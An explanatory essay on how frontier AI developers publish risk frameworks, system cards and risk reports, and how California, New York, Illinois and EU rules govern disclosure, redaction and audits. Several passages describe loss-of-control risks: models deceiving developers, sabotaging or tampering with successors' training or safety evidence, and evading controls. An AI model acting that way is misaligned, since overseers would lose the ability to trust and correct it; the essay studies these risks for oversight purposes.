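# Publishing AI audit results and risk frameworks: what transparency achieves and what it can give away

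## What do AI companies publish about severe risks?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the severe harm those models could cause and what they do to guard against it. Some of these documents are standing policies, while others report on a single model or on all the models a company has in use. Outside organisations have published critiques of a few of these documents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, voluntarily issued the first of these standing policies in September 2023. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now make parts of this practice compulsory.

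Researchers and lawmakers call the most capable general-purpose models frontier models, but they don't quite agree on which models qualify. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. US state laws set a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveyed developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers these policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Most treat chemical weapons together with biological ones. Several also cover loss of control, meaning a model that deceives its developers or acts against their intentions in ways they cannot correct.

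The weapons and cyber risks have already changed how companies release models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, some for less than $50 a run. Loss of control is harder to picture, but Anthropic worries, for example, that a model used heavily inside an AI company would have the opportunity to tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

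Outsiders can check very little of this. The developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and which results it left out, and it may use a model internally before the public has heard of it. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. They add that some of the secrecy is legitimate, because the details can be commercially valuable or useful to an attacker. Developers that give outsiders access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees.

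### The risk framework

A risk framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models, including what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. It is the first document to cover a model and usually exists before the model does. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the name Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides the contents of these frameworks into four parts: finding the risks, judging how large they are, reducing them, and settling who in the company makes decisions and who checks them.

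Most frameworks center on an "if-then" rule: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have a specified safeguard in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. One test for this is an uplift trial, which measures how much further novices get with the model than without it. Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model. The safeguards for models past the threshold include automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges, access checks for trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from the filters, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters,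 and security measures against theft of the model.

If-then rules can require safeguards at different stages. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Stelling and colleagues argue that a complete rule also needs a commitment to pause development or release if the developer cannot achieve the safeguard.

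METR broke the twelve policies that existed in December 2025 into nine elements and counted how many policies contained each.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft of the files that make up the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse by people with access | 12 |
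| Halting release | When the company would hold a model back | 9 |
| Halting development | When the company would stop building it | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that draws out everything the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the policy changes | 12 |

The counts measure whether a policy includes an element, not how good that element is, which much later research examines. Even by this measure, three of the twelve policies, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, had no capability thresholds, so they lacked the "if" half of the rule. The low figure for elicitation matters because a model can look weaker than it is when testers prompt it carelessly. Policies that share the same label also differ in the risks they cover. Cohere's, for example, deals more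 with malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination than with catastrophe.

Anthropic pioneered this kind of framework but has since loosened its own. In the July 2026 version, it keeps its thresholds but explains that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed them. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control, instead of tying thresholds to fixed safety levels as in earlier versions. Anthropic also separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. Readers learn more about which risks worry Anthropic and how it intends to reason about them than about what would make it stop.

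### The system card and the transparency report

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, its own report on the model's tests, behaviour and safeguards. The system card is public and has a narrower scope than the framework, because it covers what the company found when it examined that particular model.

A transparency report, a term from California law, contains much of the same information as a system card, and developers often make it part of the card. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, it gives the model's release date, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its intended uses and restrictions, and a summary of the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments. The European counterpart is the model report, which is written for a regulator rather than the public. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* described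 it as basically a system card that goes to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI.

Companies publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the company would ordinarily not have one, although it may be the most capable model the company has. Even a long list of test results is not in itself a judgement of how much danger remains.

### The risk report

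A risk report is meant to show how much risk remains from a developer's models once safeguards are in place. In it, the developer argues, with evidence, that this risk is at a stated level.

Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025. Anthropic (2026) says it then found it increasingly hard to rule out that its newest models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it turned these reports into a regular series covering several kinds of risk.

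Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models it has released, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each danger, the company describes how the harm could happen, the evidence about what its models can do and tend to do, and the safeguards in place. It then estimates the remaining risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify it. Staff experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. It then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. At least 200 employees can read the full version, while the public gets a version with passages removed to protect secrets or security.

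The second report in the series appeared in August 2026 and was 186 pages long. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it covered four kinds of threat and raised the rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company assigns these ratings itself, which is the obvious reason to want someone else to review them.

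### Evaluation, external review and audit

Outsiders check a developer's work in three ways that are easy to confuse, partly because the same organisation may do more than one of them.

In a third-party evaluation, an outside body tests a model and writes up what the model could do under the test conditions. Its agreement with the developer determines how much of the write-up the public can read. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and published summaries in June and September 2026.

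An external review critiques a developer's own risk report, mainly by assessing whether the evidence supports the conclusion. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, which argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Reviews can be much narrower than the reports they examine. METR (2026) reviewed only the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, and METR's *Updates* page lists two reviews of the August report, published in October and November, each covering a single section.

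Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research and also omits so much that a public reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's oversight trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a version of the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they think the public redactions are reasonable. They can publish anything except confidential information.

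A third-party audit examines the company as well as the model, including whether the company follows its rules. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

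Suppose a developer claims that its filters block questions about weapons in all its products. An evaluator tries to get past the filters. A reviewer considers whether working filters would reduce the risk to the stated level. An auditor checks logs and systems to establish that the filters were on everywhere, all the time. The auditor's check matters in practice. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its own filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

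Auditing in this full sense is still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from limited checks that rely on information from the company to an audit that could rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, left auditing and regulatory compliance out of its report on third-party assessments. Anthropic's closest equivalent to an audit is a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. By design, the review does not assess whether the outcomes were good. The terms are also used inconsistently. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, while the company itself refers to external and procedural reviews.

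### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. Each agreed to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more companies joined afterwards.

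Naver and Magic published risk frameworks in the summer of 2024, and seven more companies (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI) did so in February 2025, bringing the total to twelve. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version up to the summer of 2026 and still found twelve developers. The number of versions has grown, however, and Anthropic alone has published nine.

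METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lets readers account for all twenty signatories. Besides the twelve, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six had published nothing that met the commitment: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish full frameworks. It also urged Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to do so, two leading Chinese developers that never signed the commitments.

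## What must be published by law, and what may be withheld?

State law now requires AI developers to publish some of the documents they began publishing voluntarily. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's briefing. It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's is in force.

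Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the state laws share a template, and whole paragraphs match almost word for word. Illinois's law departs from the template most. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights the state's requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York has.

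The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) details how companies that sign it will meet those duties. It requires them to send much more information to a regulator than the state laws do, and to publish less.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice |
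|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| Public | Risk framework; transparency report for each new model | Same | Same, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to reduce risk |
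| Officials only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Full model report; incident reports |
| Audit | None | None | Annual and independent | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, other laws | Same | Same | For the regulator's copy of the model report, national security law only |
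| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | Set by the AI Act, not the Code |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Code issued July 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

### The template

The enacted California text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

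Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
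- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

Each large developer must write a risk framework, publish it prominently on its website and comply with it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors, and manages the risk from using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

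California sets no standard for what a good framework would contain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that legislative staff wrote for a September 2025 hearing, says developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company with high thresholds and weak safeguards can therefore meet the publication duty. But a large developer that breaks its own framework is liable to a penalty. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company puts it in its legal framework, and stays enforceable until the company amends the framework and publishes its reasons. New York's wording is slightly more demanding. A developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" them.

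Frontier developers must publish the transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to include only the basic product details. Large developers must add the risk summaries, which also cover how much outside evaluators took part and what other steps the company took under its framework. Illinois requires these summaries to be machine-readable.

Deployment, which means making the model available to a third party, triggers the report. Internal use does not count as deployment, and neither does giving someone access mainly for evaluation.

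All three states also forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and forbid large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban seems to cover blog posts and interviews too, since it is not limited to the compulsory documents. It does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects honest mistakes about a model's abilities.

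Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty clauses in all three laws cover only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skipped its transparency report would break the law without facing a fine under these clauses.

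### What only officials see

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California, these summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule. None of the laws requires a particular test of a model in internal use, although the developer's framework must cover how it assesses the risk.

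Members of the public cannot get these summaries through a public-records request. California's legislature justified the exemption in the act by stating that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. (New York's exemption cites the wrong section of the act for the summaries, which looks like a drafting error.) The most capable models may be used internally for months before release, so the summaries are probably the largest body of risk information that the laws keep from the public.

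Incident reports are confidential too. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

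Theft of model weights has to be reported as theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer's most dangerous model was stolen last week and no one has been hurt yet, the developer might not have to report it under this rule, even though early warning would be most useful then.

The public will learn about incidents from annual government reports, which may contain only anonymized and aggregated information. California's are due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. Officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

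New York's office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds they would help safety and transparency. One example in the act is information after an incident. New York could therefore end up with broader publication duties than California without a new vote in the legislature. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to certain definitions, and those changes take effect only if lawmakers adopt them.

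### What California took out

SB 53 followed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut a model down, and risk assessments subject to third-party auditing. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53.

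The bill was considerably stronger in the summer of 2025 than when it became law. An earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and prepared for a hearing on 16 July, set out a plan for annual independent audits from 2030. Auditors would have checked whether a developer followed its safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's practices. The developer would have kept the full report and sent the attorney general a high-level summary within 30 days, to be included in an annual public report.

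The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It also reported the main practical objection, that few qualified auditors existed and the field had no settled standards. It responded by delaying the duty by four years so that a market could develop, and argued that creating such markets is part of a government's job.

By September the bill no longer required audits. The committee wrote that the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns, and listed the other changes. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use instead of publishing the assessments. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still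 opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

A comparison of the July plan with the enacted text turns up further losses that matter for outside scrutiny:

- Transparency reports would have given the results of risk assessments and the reasoning behind them. Large developers now owe only summaries.
- Developers would have disclosed how long outside evaluators had access to a model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the company placed on what they could tell the public or the government. A developer now has to summarise only the extent to which evaluators were involved. The contract terms that outsiders seldom see can stay out of sight.
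- Any unauthorized access to model weights would have been a reportable incident, whether or not it hurt anyone. So would the first time a model crossed one of the company's own capability thresholds.
- The July text covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The enacted definition covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who closely directs a model during an attack would seem to fall outside it.

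With one change, lawmakers instead broadened the definition of a catastrophic risk, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

New York's bill had a similar history. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the bill originally required third-party auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement. In July 2025 the California committee reported that New York's maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million.

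### The Illinois audit

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped, and its audits start two years earlier than California's would have. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later. The duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028, but large developers must summarise assessments made under that framework from 2027. This mismatch should matter little in practice, because California already requires a framework.

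The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the publication duties. That section also bans misleading statements, sets rules on redaction and requires the company to follow the framework, so the auditor has to establish what the company actually did. An auditor who took the text literally would compare the public documents with the full ones and check whether each redaction was necessary. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is any good.

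The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be competent to do the work and have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because there are so few such people.

Auditors have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. In return, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, make auditors read material on its premises, stop them from keeping or removing documents, and bind them to confidentiality. These rules reduce the chance of a leak, but they could leave an auditor with little evidence if the developer later disputed a finding.

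The audit report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority;
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them;
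- the methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". This goes further than an earlier California plan, under which the public would have seen only a summary in a government publication. The developer can word the summary favorably, but readers will be able to compare it with the unredacted parts of the auditor's report.

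Developers must also send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. If officials ask for access to the report, they get it "with redactions", within the limits of the act's redaction clause. This wording appeared in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in the Senate on 19 May, and the bill that went to the governor kept it unchanged. Lawmakers did revise other parts of the bill in between, cutting two sentences about people who modify someone else's model from the definition of a frontier developer.

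This is a strange choice, because the usual reason to withhold a trade secret from a published report is that competitors would read it. Giving the attorney general a copy need not carry that risk, and the act exempts any unredacted audit report held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, along with the auditor's notes and working papers. The exemption suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain the full report sometimes, yet the audit provisions give them no way to demand it. The attorney general might get it in a lawsuit or through ordinary investigative powers. The developer must still keep a complete copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

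Without such a step, the auditor is the only outsider with a right to see everything. Suppose an auditor finds that a company ignored its own threshold for cyberattacks, and the explanation depends on how a confidential test works. The attorney general, who alone can seek a penalty, might receive a report with the evidence for the violation redacted, though officials would still know from the finding where to investigate.

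### The redaction clause

All three states let developers redact the documents they publish, under essentially the same clause. A developer may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

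If a company's testers found a way past its filters for questions about biological weapons, the company could remove the method from the published document on public-safety grounds. It would then have to tell readers something like "we removed a description of a technique for bypassing our filters, because publishing it would help people misuse the model". It would have a much harder time justifying the removal of the fact that the filters had failed, because neither embarrassment nor general commercial sensitivity is a listed ground for withholding information. The Illinois act lets a developer restrict how auditors handle both trade secrets and "confidential business information", but of the two, only trade secrets justify a cut in the published document.

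The clause lets the developer alone make the first decision about what to redact. No official has to approve a redaction beforehand, and readers have no right to challenge one. The developer also doesn't have to weigh the harm of publishing against the public's interest in knowing, so a trade secret that bears directly on safety gets the same protection as one that doesn't. The explanation for a redaction can be vague when a precise one would reveal too much, which is reasonable for a security flaw but makes bad redactions hard to spot. The main safeguard is the five-year retention rule, which preserves the evidence in case an attorney general later suspects that a company hid something improper.

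Developers can also withhold a great deal without redacting anything. The risk section of a transparency report is a summary, so the company decides what to include. If it never mentions a test, readers see no redaction and the company owes no explanation. The ban on misleading statements limits this only if the omission makes the rest of the report deceptive. Companies therefore have a mild incentive to write shorter reports, which need fewer visible redactions.

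### What the EU regulator receives

The EU Code deals with severe risks in its Safety and Security chapter. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The California committee noted in July 2025 that the AI Act's compute threshold is a tenth of California's.

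Signatories write a model report and give the AI Office access to it by the time they put the model on the market. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must already justify why the risks are acceptable.

The full report contains much more than a transparency report under state law. It includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model), all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and an explanation of how the company ran and scored each test. For each relevant evaluation, the company adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can use these samples to check whether a score means what the company thinks it means, and they can ask for more.

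The company must also justify in detail why it accepts the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, it has to update the report. It describes its security measures and, in broad terms, how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it generally sends an updated report at least every six months. It also includes available reports from outside evaluators, subject to existing confidentiality obligations, and the evaluators still decide whether to publish their findings.

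A company would want to hide much of this from competitors and attackers. The AI Office still receives it unredacted, including any trade secrets, unless a national security law that binds the company requires redactions. Illinois officials, by comparison, can receive an audit report with the trade secrets already removed.

The public gets less information under Europe's rules than under California's. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, an unofficial guide from July 2025, says signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks. That condition leaves room to dispute when a signatory must publish, whereas a large developer in California must always publish its framework. The guide gave 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Most of the leading developers operate in both places, so a European reader can usually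 consult what California makes them publish. Californian officials have no equivalent right to the evidence that goes to the AI Office.

### How the state laws could give way to federal rules

Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers. California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject, so developers face at most one set of these rules per state.

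All three states also let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter rules, which developers can then follow instead of the state's. In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports. In Illinois, complying with a designated federal regime can satisfy the whole act, including its publication duties, but only if that regime requires independent audits that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois or at least as strict.

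## Why publish instead of reporting to a regulator in confidence?

The EU's AI Office receives test results and trade secrets that the public never sees, while California makes companies publish a shorter account. The European approach is attractive if the aim is to prevent disasters, because officials can study the sensitive parts without revealing them to attackers. The case for publication therefore depends on what it does better than a confidential report.

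### What publication could do

Publishing a framework commits a company to a promise that other people can check, provided the promise is specific enough to break and someone can see when the company breaks it. A regulator holding the same document in confidence could probably enforce it better than the public could, because officials can demand internal records. Publication mainly adds people who might notice a breach. An engineer who has never seen a confidential filing can't tell that a rushed release violates it. California legally protects some of these people. As Singer and Phillips-Robins explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), large developers must set up anonymous reporting channels and may not retaliate against risk staff who reasonably report a substantial danger to the public. The drawback of publishing is that it gives a company a reason to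 word its promises more vaguely, since others will hold it to them.

Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes that the company missed. Suppose a company reports that novices did no better at planning a biological attack with its model than without it. A biologist who reads the details might see that the task was too hard for anyone in either group to finish, so the test could not have revealed any help from the model. The biologist could not spot this flaw if the company had said only that the risk was low. Outsiders may also need permission to run their own tests. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and that more than 350 researchers and advocates called for legal protection in March 2024. Regulators can look for errors too, with better access but fewer people. Bommasani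 and colleagues argue that policy should often favor public disclosure because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm from a technology.

Publishing lets companies copy each other's methods, if the account is detailed enough to use. It also exposes companies that lag behind. If companies' policies had not been public, METR could not have counted the ones that lacked capability thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which a company that departs from good practice attracts scrutiny, but they expect this when someone verifies the disclosures. Without verification, companies might compete over whose report reads best. A confidential filing does little to improve other companies' practices unless the regulator passes good ideas on. Companies can also share methods privately, which would suit techniques too sensitive to publish.

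Customers, staff and investors learn nothing from a confidential report, although a regulator could publish a grade based on it. To act on a published report, they have to understand it, care about it and have an alternative to the company. An investor may worry about lawsuits, and an engineer may have several job offers. Customers have a weaker reason to act, because most victims of an AI-assisted weapon would be people who never bought the model. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that individuals can't opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

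Lawmakers need evidence about what companies do and how well it works. A confidential report would work well for officials who are buying AI systems or deciding whom to investigate. But legislators argue in public, so they benefit more from evidence they can cite, and publication also makes it available to legislators in other states and countries. The evidence still has to cover the companies that matter. Singer and Phillips-Robins pointed out in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's computing threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

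### Would companies publish without a law?

A careful company might publish voluntarily because it gains when readers know that it is careful. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) showed that under certain conditions the careless ones would reveal themselves too. Grossman imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Any seller with apples therefore does best by stating the true number. Paul Milgrom worked out a game-theoretic version at about the same time. Economists call the result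 unraveling, because the best sellers disclose first and the rest have to follow.

Suppose four AI companies have safety levels of 90, 70, 40 and 10. Customers know the four levels but not which company has which, and a company earns one point of income for each point of safety customers believe it has. If nobody publishes, customers judge every company at the average, 52.5, so the company at 90 gains by publishing. Customers then judge the other three at their average, 40, so the company at 70 publishes as well. The remaining two average 25, so the company at 40 has a reason to publish too. Only the company at 10 stays silent, and customers can work out its level from its silence.

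Now suppose that publishing takes 20 points from a company, through staff time and secrets that rivals can use. The company at 90 would keep 70, which is more than the 52.5 it would get if it stayed silent. The company at 70 would keep 50, which is more than the 40 it would get if it stayed silent. But the company at 40 would keep only 20, so it stays silent, as does the company at 10, and customers judge both at 25. They underrate the company at 40 by 15 points and overrate the company at 10 by 15. The general result is that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some level of quality disclose. Dranove and Jin (2010), in the research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit this result to Grossman and Hart and to Jovanovic.

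A law that makes all four companies publish gives the worst one a reason to improve. While that company can stay silent, raising its level from 10 to 30 earns it nothing, because publishing would still cost too much and customers wouldn't see the change. Once it has to publish, the same improvement is worth 20 points.

A broad right to redact can lead companies to withhold their scores again. Suppose the company at 90 has to remove its score because the details would help attackers, and the law lets any company do the same without showing that it needs to. The company at 10 then removes its score too. Customers can't tell which redaction was necessary, so they judge both companies at 50. The company at 40 would do worse than that by publishing, so it also redacts, and customers judge all three at about 47. The table shows how customers would judge each company in the four situations.

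| True level | Voluntary, free | Voluntary, costs 20 | Compulsory | Compulsory, with easy redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 47 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 47 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 47 |

When redaction is easy, the worst company looks better than it did without any law, because some redactions are justified and readers can't tell which. If readers knew that none were justified, they would assume the worst about every gap, and all but the worst companies would again have a reason to disclose. It therefore matters whether anyone checks a company's reasons for redacting.

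The AI market also departs from Grossman's conditions in ways unrelated to cost. He assumed that sellers know their own quality, but AI companies are often unsure how dangerous their models are. He also assumed that a third party could easily verify sellers' claims, which is true of a diamond's weight but not of a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A company's claim that its safeguards are adequate is closer to the doctor's. Dranove and Jin add that disclosure can reduce demand for a whole industry, which is why even the makers of less harmful cigarettes were reluctant to discuss long-term harm. An AI company with good safeguards might likewise hesitate to publish a result that scared customers away from AI altogether.

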